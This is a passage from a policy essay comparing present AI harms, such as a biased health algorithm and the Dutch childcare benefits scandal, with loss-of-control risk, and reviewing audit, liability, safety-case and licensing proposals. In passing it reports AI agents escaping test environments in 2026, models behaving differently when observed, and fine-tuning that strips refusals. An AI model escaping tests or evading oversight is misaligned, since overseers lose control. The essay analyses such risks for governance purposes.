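- If officials decided that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, the parent could not get a payment plan.

The committee's remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, but it still concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The rules and the people applying them could therefore ruin a family without an algorithm, though the algorithm may have influenced which families they ruined.

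The second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024), did examine the use of data. It found that officials had used risk profiles in ways that made some groups more likely to come under suspicion and violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment. It also found many other causes. The law made claimants responsible for getting complicated information right, then treated their mistakes as fraud. Governments cut the budgets of the agencies that paid benefits. The agencies responded with "business cases", in which recovered money justified the cost of more checks, which gave them a reason to look for fraud where there was none. MPs and journalists called for toughness, and administrative judges let it happen.

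The business cases resemble a badly chosen reward, since officials pursued recovered money when the real aim was to stop fraud. But this reward shaped the behavior of people in an institution, so better AI design would not have changed it. The use of nationality also looks like a choice, because nobody had to find a hidden flaw in the software to see that it would treat people with a second passport differently.

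The scandal doesn't fit the other root cause, competition, very well either, because a tax authority has no competitors. The pressure on it came from politicians and budget cuts, not from market rivals as in the essay's account of companies. Weak accountability does fit very well, because ministers, parliament and the courts all failed for years to stop the policy.

A fairer algorithm would have spared some families an unjust investigation, but it wouldn't have reduced the penalty for those it still selected. That required a hardship clause in the law, repayments in proportion to the error, and judges willing to apply ordinary principles of fairness, which they did only from October 2019. The MPs on the second inquiry recommended several measures, only some of which relate to AI: a larger budget for the data protection authority, legal accountability for discrimination by the government,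 easier access to legal aid, and a right to personal contact with officials.

### How far the causes are shared

The health algorithm is good evidence that one technical fault, using a proxy in place of the real goal, causes harm today and could cause worse harm later. The Dutch scandal is good evidence that a powerful institution can do great damage when nobody holds it accountable for its decisions. In the argument about loss of control, the first case is relevant to how systems get the wrong goals, and the second to what happens when organisations stop checking.

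Neither case involved a system resisting correction, the step that makes loss of control distinctive. The developer only had to change the health algorithm's target to change its scores. The researchers could also name a better target, illness, but nobody can write down an equally good one for an agent that is supposed to do almost any task a person might give it. Repairing every biased risk score in the country would teach a researcher a lot about stand-ins and accountability, but almost nothing about how to keep control of a system that can hack. The consensus papers' use of "often" is therefore about right, but Brauner and Chan's claim that the two problems "share a common core" is too strong.

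A more careful version of the argument had appeared two months before their essay, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, the fairness-conference paper that Krueger and Maharaj co-wrote. Alan Chan was the first of its 22 authors. The group treated agency as a matter of degree and named four features that increase it:

- how much a system can achieve without being told how to do it
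- how directly it affects the world, without a person in between
- how strongly its designers have built or trained it to pursue a goal
- how far ahead it plans

Old and new systems can be compared on these four features of agency. The health algorithm had a goal, but it did only one thing, made no plans, and for most patients had a doctor between its score and any decision. An AI agent that works for days on a company's computers ranks higher on all four. Chan and his colleagues expected greater agency to bring widespread, lasting effects, often for people who are already marginalised. They also insisted that calling a system agentic doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility for the harm it does. This addresses a concern about blame that "Stochastic Parrots" raised and the consensus papers never mention.

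Their account explains what changes between a risk score and an autonomous agent, while a list of root causes covers only what the two have in common. The account can't show whether the dangers only increase from one to the other or whether correction stops working at some point.

### Four remedies and two kinds of system

Shared remedies are easier to test than shared causes, because one can ask what a particular measure would do. The table shows how four measures would apply to a welfare system that discriminates and to a frontier model that acts autonomously.

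| Remedy | Biased welfare system | Autonomous frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Outsiders compare errors and penalties across groups of claimants | Outsiders test whether the model can hack, copy itself or behave differently when observed |
| Incident reporting | An agency collects complaints until a pattern appears | A developer reports single events, such as an escape from a test |
| Liability | Claimants get compensation from the state or its supplier | The developer pays for harm it could have foreseen |
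| Compute monitoring | Almost no effect, since a risk score needs little computing power | Governments learn who is training the largest models |

Auditing is the strongest candidate for a shared remedy. Brauner and Chan point out that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they think audits could also catch a system that subverts human control. One law could require both kinds of test. The AI Now Institute's *Appendix 3 Comparison of FDA Mechanisms and AI Regulatory Proposals* describes proposed risk assessments that may combine safety testing with tests for disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group than for another.

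The health algorithm also shows how an audit can miss bias. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer asks developers to run basic checks, including "a parity of predictions", before a product reaches a patient. Such a check could have missed the bias he found in his own study, because the algorithm predicted costs almost equally accurately for both groups. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional test of validity would have cleared the model. An auditor has to know what the system is for and compare its output with that purpose.

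An audit of this kind can need little data if it makes the right comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that helps find the biased target using the records of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data. Outsiders auditing a frontier model need far deeper access, specialists in hacking or biology, and a way to handle a model that can detect that it is being tested. Both kinds of audit rely on the legal principle that outsiders may inspect a system, but they require mostly different skills.

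Present and future harms have less in common when it comes to incident reporting. An escape from a test environment is a single event, and the developer is usually the first to know. When OpenAI's models escaped in 2026, the company could stop its own training runs. Discrimination seldom looks like a single event, so a reporting rule written for escapes would miss it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, each parent saw one letter about one family, and only someone who compared thousands of letters could have seen a pattern.

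The Dutch government did receive warnings. In August 2013, officials pointed out that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who hadn't understood the rules. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported on several hundred families, but the case was regarded as isolated and its problems as already solved. More reports would probably have changed little, since no one who received them had to act. That lesson does apply to frontier AI, because a regulator who learns that an AI system has escaped but can't order the company to stop is in much the same position as the officials who read the Ombudsman's report.

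Liability is the only one of the four that the Center for AI Safety names in its note. The center quotes the AI Now Institute's warning that developers of general-purpose AI could use a standard disclaimer to push all responsibility onto smaller firms that build on their models. The center argues that if developers had to pay, victims of bias or misinformation could get redress and companies would prioritize safety.

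Liability works best when a victim knows about the harm, can prove who caused it, and sues someone who can pay. A patient who isn't invited into a care programme doesn't know that an algorithm is the reason. The Dutch parents did know they had been harmed, but for years the courts sided with the tax authority. No company could pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Liability is therefore most useful for harms of middling size, such as a frontier model breaking into a hospital's computers, and weaker for discrimination that is hard to notice or prove and for the worst catastrophes.

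Compute monitoring is not a remedy for both present and future harms. Brauner and Chan introduce it as a form of democratic control, shortly after noting that the people most affected by automated welfare had little say in it. Monitoring would not give those people any say, because it only tells a government who is using large amounts of computing power and for what.

The center's note includes two other measures, human oversight and closer scrutiny of training data. Scrutiny of data could reduce bias, protect the people whose work developers copy, and perhaps prevent some wrongly specified goals. The center adds that this scrutiny would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". Only people who already think the pace is dangerous would see that as a benefit, so the two camps could support the same rule and then disagree about whether it was working.

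ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from a Washington think tank on technology policy, instead groups concerns about AI by the type of policy each needs. It puts both harmful decisions and safety risks under rules specific to AI, which gives some support to the idea of common remedies. But for job losses it recommends labour-market policies that don't target AI, and for some other concerns it recommends no new policy.

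The most serious difficulty comes from the consensus papers themselves. Bengio and his co-authors propose audits and liability rules for the few most powerful systems, and they want to spare small, predictable models undue bureaucracy. Brauner illustrated the connection between present and future harms with a hospital's risk score and a tax authority's fraud detector, neither of which is anywhere near the frontier. Even where a remedy could serve both purposes, the proposed version would have covered neither of these cases. Bengio and his co-authors write that spending on governance pays off "on multiple fronts", but this is true only if the rules also cover the systems that cause present harms. The regulators they want, with far more money and technical expertise, might still help claimants and patients if their mandate included that work.

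### Attention, money and political time

If the remedies overlap only in part, it matters whether work on one kind of harm detracts from work on the other. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that talk of extinction makes headlines and so gets more weight than it deserves, at the expense of immediate threats and of people whom society has already disadvantaged. They direct much of their criticism at longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They note that the philosopher William MacAskill, who defends longtermism, accepts that it would direct resources away from the global poor. They still recommend taking the risk of extinction seriously alongside other concerns.

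Jecker and her colleagues' point about longtermism is weaker against the consensus papers, which describe a danger that could be only years away. Brauner and Chan say that twenty years is a short time to build global institutions. People can fear for their own children without holding a theory about the far future. Jecker and her colleagues also argue that warnings divert attention, but they don't measure whether this happens.

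Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025, reports their three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked how worried participants were about various risks.

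Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. If warnings about extinction made people worry less about other dangers, an experiment of this size should have found at least some sign of it. The result is strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction charge, that ordinary people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination.

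Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are weaker evidence about years of news coverage, since participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards. More importantly, the experiments measured concern, and a person can worry about two things as easily as one. They didn't cover research funding or political time, which are limited and which researchers and campaigners compete for. A foundation that gives a grant to one laboratory can't give the same money to another, and a parliamentary committee that spends a month on rules for frontier models has a month less for welfare software.

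"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That could help research on both present and future harms, because both fields would have far more money than they have now and disputes over how to divide it would matter less. The paper doesn't propose a split.

Warnings about extinction could increase or reduce the time politicians spend on present harms. They may bring ministers to AI who would otherwise have ignored it, and some of those ministers may then take an interest in discrimination. Or ministers may deal with frontier AI and consider the subject closed. The *Science* article is a small example of such crowding out, because the printed version omitted the paragraph that denied any need to choose between the two subjects, probably for lack of space. One article proves little about parliaments, but it shows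 that people who sincerely want to cover both subjects may still drop one when space runs out.

### What the two research fields have in common

If present and future harms share causes and remedies, researchers in AI ethics and AI safety should often work on the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,550 papers to test this. The 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups, along with some individual researchers.

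The researchers first used software to find words and topics that occur together, and from these they built lists of the risks and remedies that each field discusses. One researcher then read all the titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories, once using the list for the paper's own field and once using both lists combined. The combined list revealed overlaps because it allowed ethics papers to be placed in safety categories and vice versa.

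They highlight seven areas of risk that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study, including systems nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, secrecy about data, malicious use, and models that fail when conditions change. The two groups often have different aims when they study the same subject. Ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold a system to account after it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. When conditions change, ethics researchers check whether a model is still fair, and safety researchers check whether it still works.

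The differences between the two fields are just as marked. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in their studies, while safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers have few methods for reducing bias, and ethics researchers rarely study how to monitor a model's written reasoning or the danger that AI systems might improve themselves. Some of the topics that only one field studies are the ones its members care about most, such as recourse for people rejected by an automated system.

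Abstracts in AI safety and AI ethics have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be part of the reason, since these tools make all scientific prose sound similar. The method is also limited because one person sorted the papers using only their abstracts, and a paper whose abstract mentions governance may contain little about it. The choice of laboratories affects what counts as safety, and the study leaves out blogs and forums, where safety researchers have much of their debate. The study is decent evidence that the two fields share subjects, but weaker evidence that a solution from one would work in the other.

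Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways the camps can deal with each other. The camps can attack or ignore each other. In "compartmentalized coexistence", they share a platform, and each states its priorities without addressing the disagreements. In "critical bridging", they set out where they differ, define problems that concern both, and build something together, such as a scheme for testing AI systems.

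By this standard, the consensus papers mostly achieve coexistence. Bengio and his co-authors mention both kinds of harm, declare that there is no conflict, and then write about autonomous AI. They don't say where the camps disagree or what to do when a measure helps one aim and not the other. A few of their proposals go further, such as assessing risk in its social context. Chan and his colleagues came closer to bridging the camps, because they took a safety subject to an ethics conference, explained it in the audience's terms, and addressed the audience's strongest objection. They also had more room to do this, a whole paper rather than the single paragraph available in the consensus papers.

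Coexistence may have been the most that so many authors could agree on in a few pages. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging the two sides, admit that they set aside cases where the sides want incompatible things, and that compromise can weaken regulation. A group may do more good by rejecting a bad joint proposal than by signing it.

### Social harms that add up to a catastrophe

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales suggests a closer connection than shared causes, in which social harms themselves become the catastrophe. He breaks the idea into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, accidents and unemployment. The second is that these harms will interact, making the total much greater than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the total will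 be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, or a permanent dictatorship.

The claim about interaction is that two harms together do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Stolen personal data, for example, could make disinformation more convincing because the sender would know whom to frighten and with what. People who no longer trust the news might then ignore a true warning about a disease created with AI's help. A society might survive each of these harms on its own.

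Bales drops most of the assumptions that the argument about loss of control relies on. In his scenario, no single actor dominates the world, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. He asks whether things could still go terribly wrong and concludes that this is plausible enough to deserve more study, though he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

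The model resembles accounts of how people might gradually lose influence, but it depends less on competition and more on harms making each other worse. This is a weakness because harms can also dampen each other. Mass unemployment might turn voters against AI and lead to strict laws, and people who distrust everything they read are harder to fool. Bales concentrates on how things could go badly and sets aside the possibility that, say, AI strengthens computer security more than it helps attackers. This is reasonable for mapping dangers, but it leaves the sizes of the interactions unknown, and the whole model depends on them.

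If he is right, the case for covering social harms and extreme risks together no longer depends on their sharing a cause or remedy. AI ethics work, such as countering disinformation or the concentration of power, would itself help prevent catastrophe. The 2023 consensus paper came close to this idea by listing social instability and a weakened sense of shared reality among the dangers, but didn't develop it.

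## What the papers asked for and what has been done

Both papers end with demands. Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to provide money and governments to make rules, and in the 2024 version they made most of the proposed rules stricter. Policy researchers had already proposed nearly all of these measures by October 2023, so a later law that resembles one of them is not evidence that the papers influenced it.

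### A third of the research budget

The most specific demand in both versions is that major technology companies and public funders each put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into "safety and ethical use". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* keeps the one-third figure, ties the money to the nine research problems it lists, and suggests ways for governments to add funding. One is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product if someone develops it.

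The authors never explain why they chose a third. They call it "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but a company that spends a third on safety and the rest on capabilities spends twice as much on capabilities. The two amounts match only if the remaining third goes to something else, which is more realistic for a public funder than for an AI company. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, estimates in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* that roughly a tenth of English-language AI research has a medical application. Much of that work is neither safety research nor an attempt to make AI more capable in general.

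The nine research problems give a rough idea of what spending would count. They include interpretability, robustness, tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against AI-enabled attacks and methods to reduce bias. But the money is also meant to ensure safety and ethical use in general, and the paper defines neither term. "Ethical use" is especially vague as a research budget item, because customers decide much of how they use a product.

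Whether a company spends a third of its AI research and development budget on safety can depend on how safety spending is defined. For a hypothetical company with a budget of $9 billion a year, a third is $3 billion. The narrow definition counts only tests for dangerous capabilities and research on understanding and controlling AI systems, while the broad one counts anything that makes products safer, fairer or more reliable.

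| Type of work | Spending ($ million) | Counts under narrow definition | Counts under broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Research on bias and effects on users | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Filters and monitoring against misuse | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Making models more reliable | 1,260 | 0 | 1,260 |
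| More capable models and new products | 6,750 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 2,250 (25%) |

The company would have to spend nearly seven times as much as it does now under the narrow definition, but only another $750 million under the broad one. It could meet the broad target by putting all of that $750 million into reliability, which customers pay for anyway, and spending nothing more on control or bias research. The narrow definition wouldn't help fairness researchers either. Their $90 million wouldn't count toward the target, so a company under pressure to reach it would have a reason to cut their funding.

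Joining the two terms leaves the split between them open, so neither field is guaranteed any of the money. A company could comply by spending the whole third on alignment and nothing on discrimination, or the reverse. Leaving the split open probably made the demand easier for all the authors to sign.

Reliability accounts for most of the gap between the two totals, and it is also the hardest item to classify. Robustness is on the authors' list, but a model that makes fewer mistakes is also more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that companies couldn't get round by relabelling their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. On that principle, most work on reliability would probably not count as safety.

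### What companies actually spend

The 2023 paper gave no figure for existing safety research. The 2024 version includes an estimate that only 1–3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. It cites two sources for this, ETO's online almanac and a report that Ashwin Acharya, one of the paper's 25 authors, had co-written.

The almanac's newer figures are similar. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 per cent of all AI research. Safety research grew by 312 per cent over that period, but the rest of the field grew too. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Combined with the figures for medical AI, that suggests safety made up just under 3 per cent of AI research. Some of the increase may come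 from changes to the database, though the share has probably kept rising since, particularly at the main machine-learning conferences. ETO uses a very broad definition of safety, so a strict count would be lower.

Publications are a poor guide to spending, because companies have good reasons to publish safety research and keep their capabilities research secret. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based on their titles. He was surprised to find that the share about safety had fallen steadily at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site that he hadn't searched, and that frontier companies rarely publish the work that improves their best models. Finke himself called the measure's connection to real effort dubious.

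Anthropic published a more direct figure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the share Bengio and his co-authors wanted, even though Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful.

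The figure covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what to count as safety. It also measures computing power, while the authors asked for a share of the budget. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, so a third would have been about $3.2 billion. If safety also received 6 per cent of that spending, it got about $580 million. The true amount could be well above that, because some safety research needs many people but little computing power.

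Computing power has the advantage that outsiders may be able to check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run, sort the jobs into categories, let auditors check the logs and publish the totals. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to enforce a share of a third, but probably not to verify one as small as Anthropic's.

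A company that reserves a minimum share for safety must also decide what to cut. Bengio and his co-authors wrote about research budgets, so more money for safety would mean less for other research. A company could instead shift computing power from serving customers to safety research. The economist Gan modelled both options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In his model, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is smaller to begin with. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. These numbers depend on assumptions nobody can check yet, such as how fast safety research reduces danger. Still, a share of the research budget may be the wrong target, since most of the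 gain in the model comes from outside that budget.

People are still making similar demands. The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) asked companies to commit a quarter of their computing power to safety once AI reaches that score on an index of capabilities. The figure comes from nuclear power stations, where safety often makes up 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs. The analogy is loose, but it is more justification than Bengio and his co-authors gave for asking for a third.

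### Reporting and whistleblowers

Both versions call for developers to register their models and report incidents, for the law to protect employees who speak out, and for governments to monitor the use of supercomputers. The 2024 version extends registration to the data sets behind a model and to its whole life cycle.

Several American states have passed laws on some of these subjects. The table draws on summaries by The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

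| Law | In effect | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

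These laws achieve much of what the papers proposed on reporting. But requiring a company to describe its safety practices doesn't ensure that those practices are good. Anthropic, which supported several such laws, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that governments need a larger role.

Governments also need people who can understand the reports. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called for regulators with far more money and talent than almost any current plan would give them. In May 2024 the University of Oxford compared the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has since asked Congress to give the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at least $84 million a year, which is just over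 1 per cent of the Food and Drug Administration figure.

### Outside audits

In 2023 the authors wanted regulators to have access to advanced systems before release. By 2024 they wanted outside auditors on site from the start of a model's development, with two kinds of access that ordinary users don't have. "White-box" access lets auditors inspect a model's inner workings instead of only reading its answers. Fine-tuning access lets them train the model further, which matters because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still have the knowledge, and a little extra training can remove the refusal.

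Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, but not until 2028. For now, most auditing is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This is close to what the papers asked for, but Anthropic can withdraw the offer. In the University of Oxford's press release, Stuart Russell had asked for regulation, not "voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

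An outside review can be useful even with limited access. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of automating research. The model had scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR could point out this weakness but couldn't make Anthropic address it.

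A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists criticises how frontier models are evaluated under Executive Order 14409, because the same part of government sets the standards and checks whether they are met, so nobody outside it is in a position to catch its mistakes.

### Liability and safety cases

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" (2023) called for frontier developers to be legally responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The 2024 version, "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", added that this should include harm that foreseeably follows from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developer can't predict. Without this addition, a company whose AI agent breaks into a bank could argue that nobody could have foreseen that particular attack, even though it knew the agent was unpredictable.

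Of the three main bills before the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. But it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The most important addition in the 2024 version is the safety case. The developer of a frontier model would have to show that the risks are acceptable before going ahead, whereas normally a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* describes safety cases as "structured arguments with falsifiable claims supported by evidence". The developer identifies what could go wrong, explains the safeguards and argues that the system won't cross certain red lines.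 Companies in aviation, medical devices and defence software already do this. Governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, have experts assess the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims later turned out to be false.

The authors think a requirement for safety cases could win support from people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become, since it is easy to show that a weak system is safe. Someone who expects AI to stay weak should therefore expect the requirement to be easy to meet.

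But the 2024 version also contains the best objection to the proposal, which is that existing tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. If that is right, a developer can't honestly argue that a powerful model is harmless just because it failed a hacking test. The developer has to argue from safeguards instead, and the evidence for those is also incomplete. Otherwise, as METR's review shows, a company may fall back on its employees' opinions when the tests are no longer informative. A regulator would then have to reject the company's case or approve it without good evidence that the model is safe.

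According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company introduced safety cases in November 2026 and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. These steps cover much of what a developer would do under the proposal. The government's part is missing, because OpenAI adopted them as its own policy and can change them.

### Licensing and the power to halt development

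The authors want governments to be ready to do much more about exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could get round human control. Their 2023 list included licensing, pausing development, controlling access, and requiring security that could withstand state-backed hackers. The 2024 version changed "pause" to "halt", extended it to deployment, and added limits on these systems' autonomy in key roles in society. The authors also wanted policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, so that governments needn't agree beforehand on how fast AI will advance.

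Critics objected that licensing would favour large companies, and Bengio replied that it would burden only developers of the largest models. He told TIME that he was more worried that companies would influence legislation until it was too weak. Russell called it "utter nonsense on stilts" to claim that large companies were cynically pushing for regulation to shut out smaller ones. He added that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies, but tens of thousands of new cafés and restaurants open every year.

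Russell's reply is mostly about motives, but a rule can protect large companies even if nobody intended it to. A food hygiene inspection also costs far less than defending a computer system against a foreign intelligence service. Bengio's reply is better because it deals with costs. Building a frontier model is already so expensive that a licence would add relatively little. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The price of chips is a much bigger barrier to small companies entering that market than a licence would be.

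Bengio's reply becomes weaker over time, because he can't keep promising both that licensing won't burden small companies and that it will cover every dangerous model. By the paper's figures for chips and training methods, the cost of reaching the same performance falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today might cost about $80 million in two years. If only the few most powerful systems need a licence, that cheaper model would not need one, although it is as dangerous as before. If every model with a dangerous capability needs a licence, small companies will eventually have to get one.

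Security rules create a second problem for competition. A company can't protect a model from state-backed hackers and also publish it for anyone to download, and freely available models are one of the few checks on the largest companies. The proposed rules would apply only to exceptionally capable systems and only until better protections exist, which reduces the harm to competition but doesn't remove it.

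Events have given some support to Bengio's worry about weak laws. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, with wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills already before Congress. He wasn't sure the draft was better than nothing, because of the state laws it would override.

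The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The authors wanted governments to be able to license development itself, a stronger power because a model can do damage before its release. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

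The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks, over AI agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such testing because it exempts research. The 2024 paper had listed the exclusion of systems still in development as a weakness of existing rules, and the investigations may show whether that exclusion matters in practice.

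### If-then commitments

Because legislation would take time, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" (2023) asked major AI companies to make if-then commitments immediately, and to make them detailed and open to independent scrutiny. For example, a company would promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until certain safeguards are in place. The 2024 version, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," added that regulators should use the best commitments to help set standards for all companies.

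Anthropic had already published a policy based on this idea, its responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, a month before the first paper. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West said the policy's central promise was that if the company believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

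In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It still publishes safety goals. One from the same month, described in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company met that goal in October, almost three months early. This is useful work, but a goal, unlike an if-then commitment, doesn't specify what a company must do if it fails. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's stock market filing that it will host outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

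Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Bengio and his co-authors had described the same pressure in their argument about losing control, and saw voluntary promises only as a way "to bridge the time until regulations are complete". Anthropic gave up its promise before the United States had a federal law to replace it.

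### Social harms under rules for frontier AI

These rules mainly target frontier systems, so they can do only a limited amount about social harms. Powers to halt development, security against foreign hackers and if-then commitments on weapons would not help someone wrongly accused of fraud because of a welfare agency's risk score.

Liability and whistleblower protection would apply more widely. Many companies now use frontier models for ordinary work, and an employer can screen job applicants with the same general-purpose model that a hacker might misuse. If that model discriminates in a way its developer could have foreseen, the developer would be liable under the proposal. Registering data sets could also help outsiders find the source of a bias. But these measures apply to the model's developer. An employer that relied on the model, or an agency that runs its own simple risk score, would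 need separate rules.

The new laws have a similar limit. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Discrimination can affect many people over the years, but it almost never happens in one incident of that size.

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and public benefits. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendment did address a present harm by banning apps that make fake nude images of people. But the Commission can already fine developers of frontier models, while companies that sell software for screening job applicants or benefit claimants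 have at least another year before the high-risk duties apply to them.

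## How later international reports cover the same range of risks

Governments, the United Nations and several groups of scientists have published longer or more formal accounts of AI's risks since the first consensus paper came out. Yoshua Bengio chaired, co-chaired or helped to steer the main ones, but they give very different amounts of space to discrimination and to loss of control, so his views alone can't explain their contents. The contents depend more on who commissioned each document, what that body excluded, and who could change the draft.

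### A report for governments

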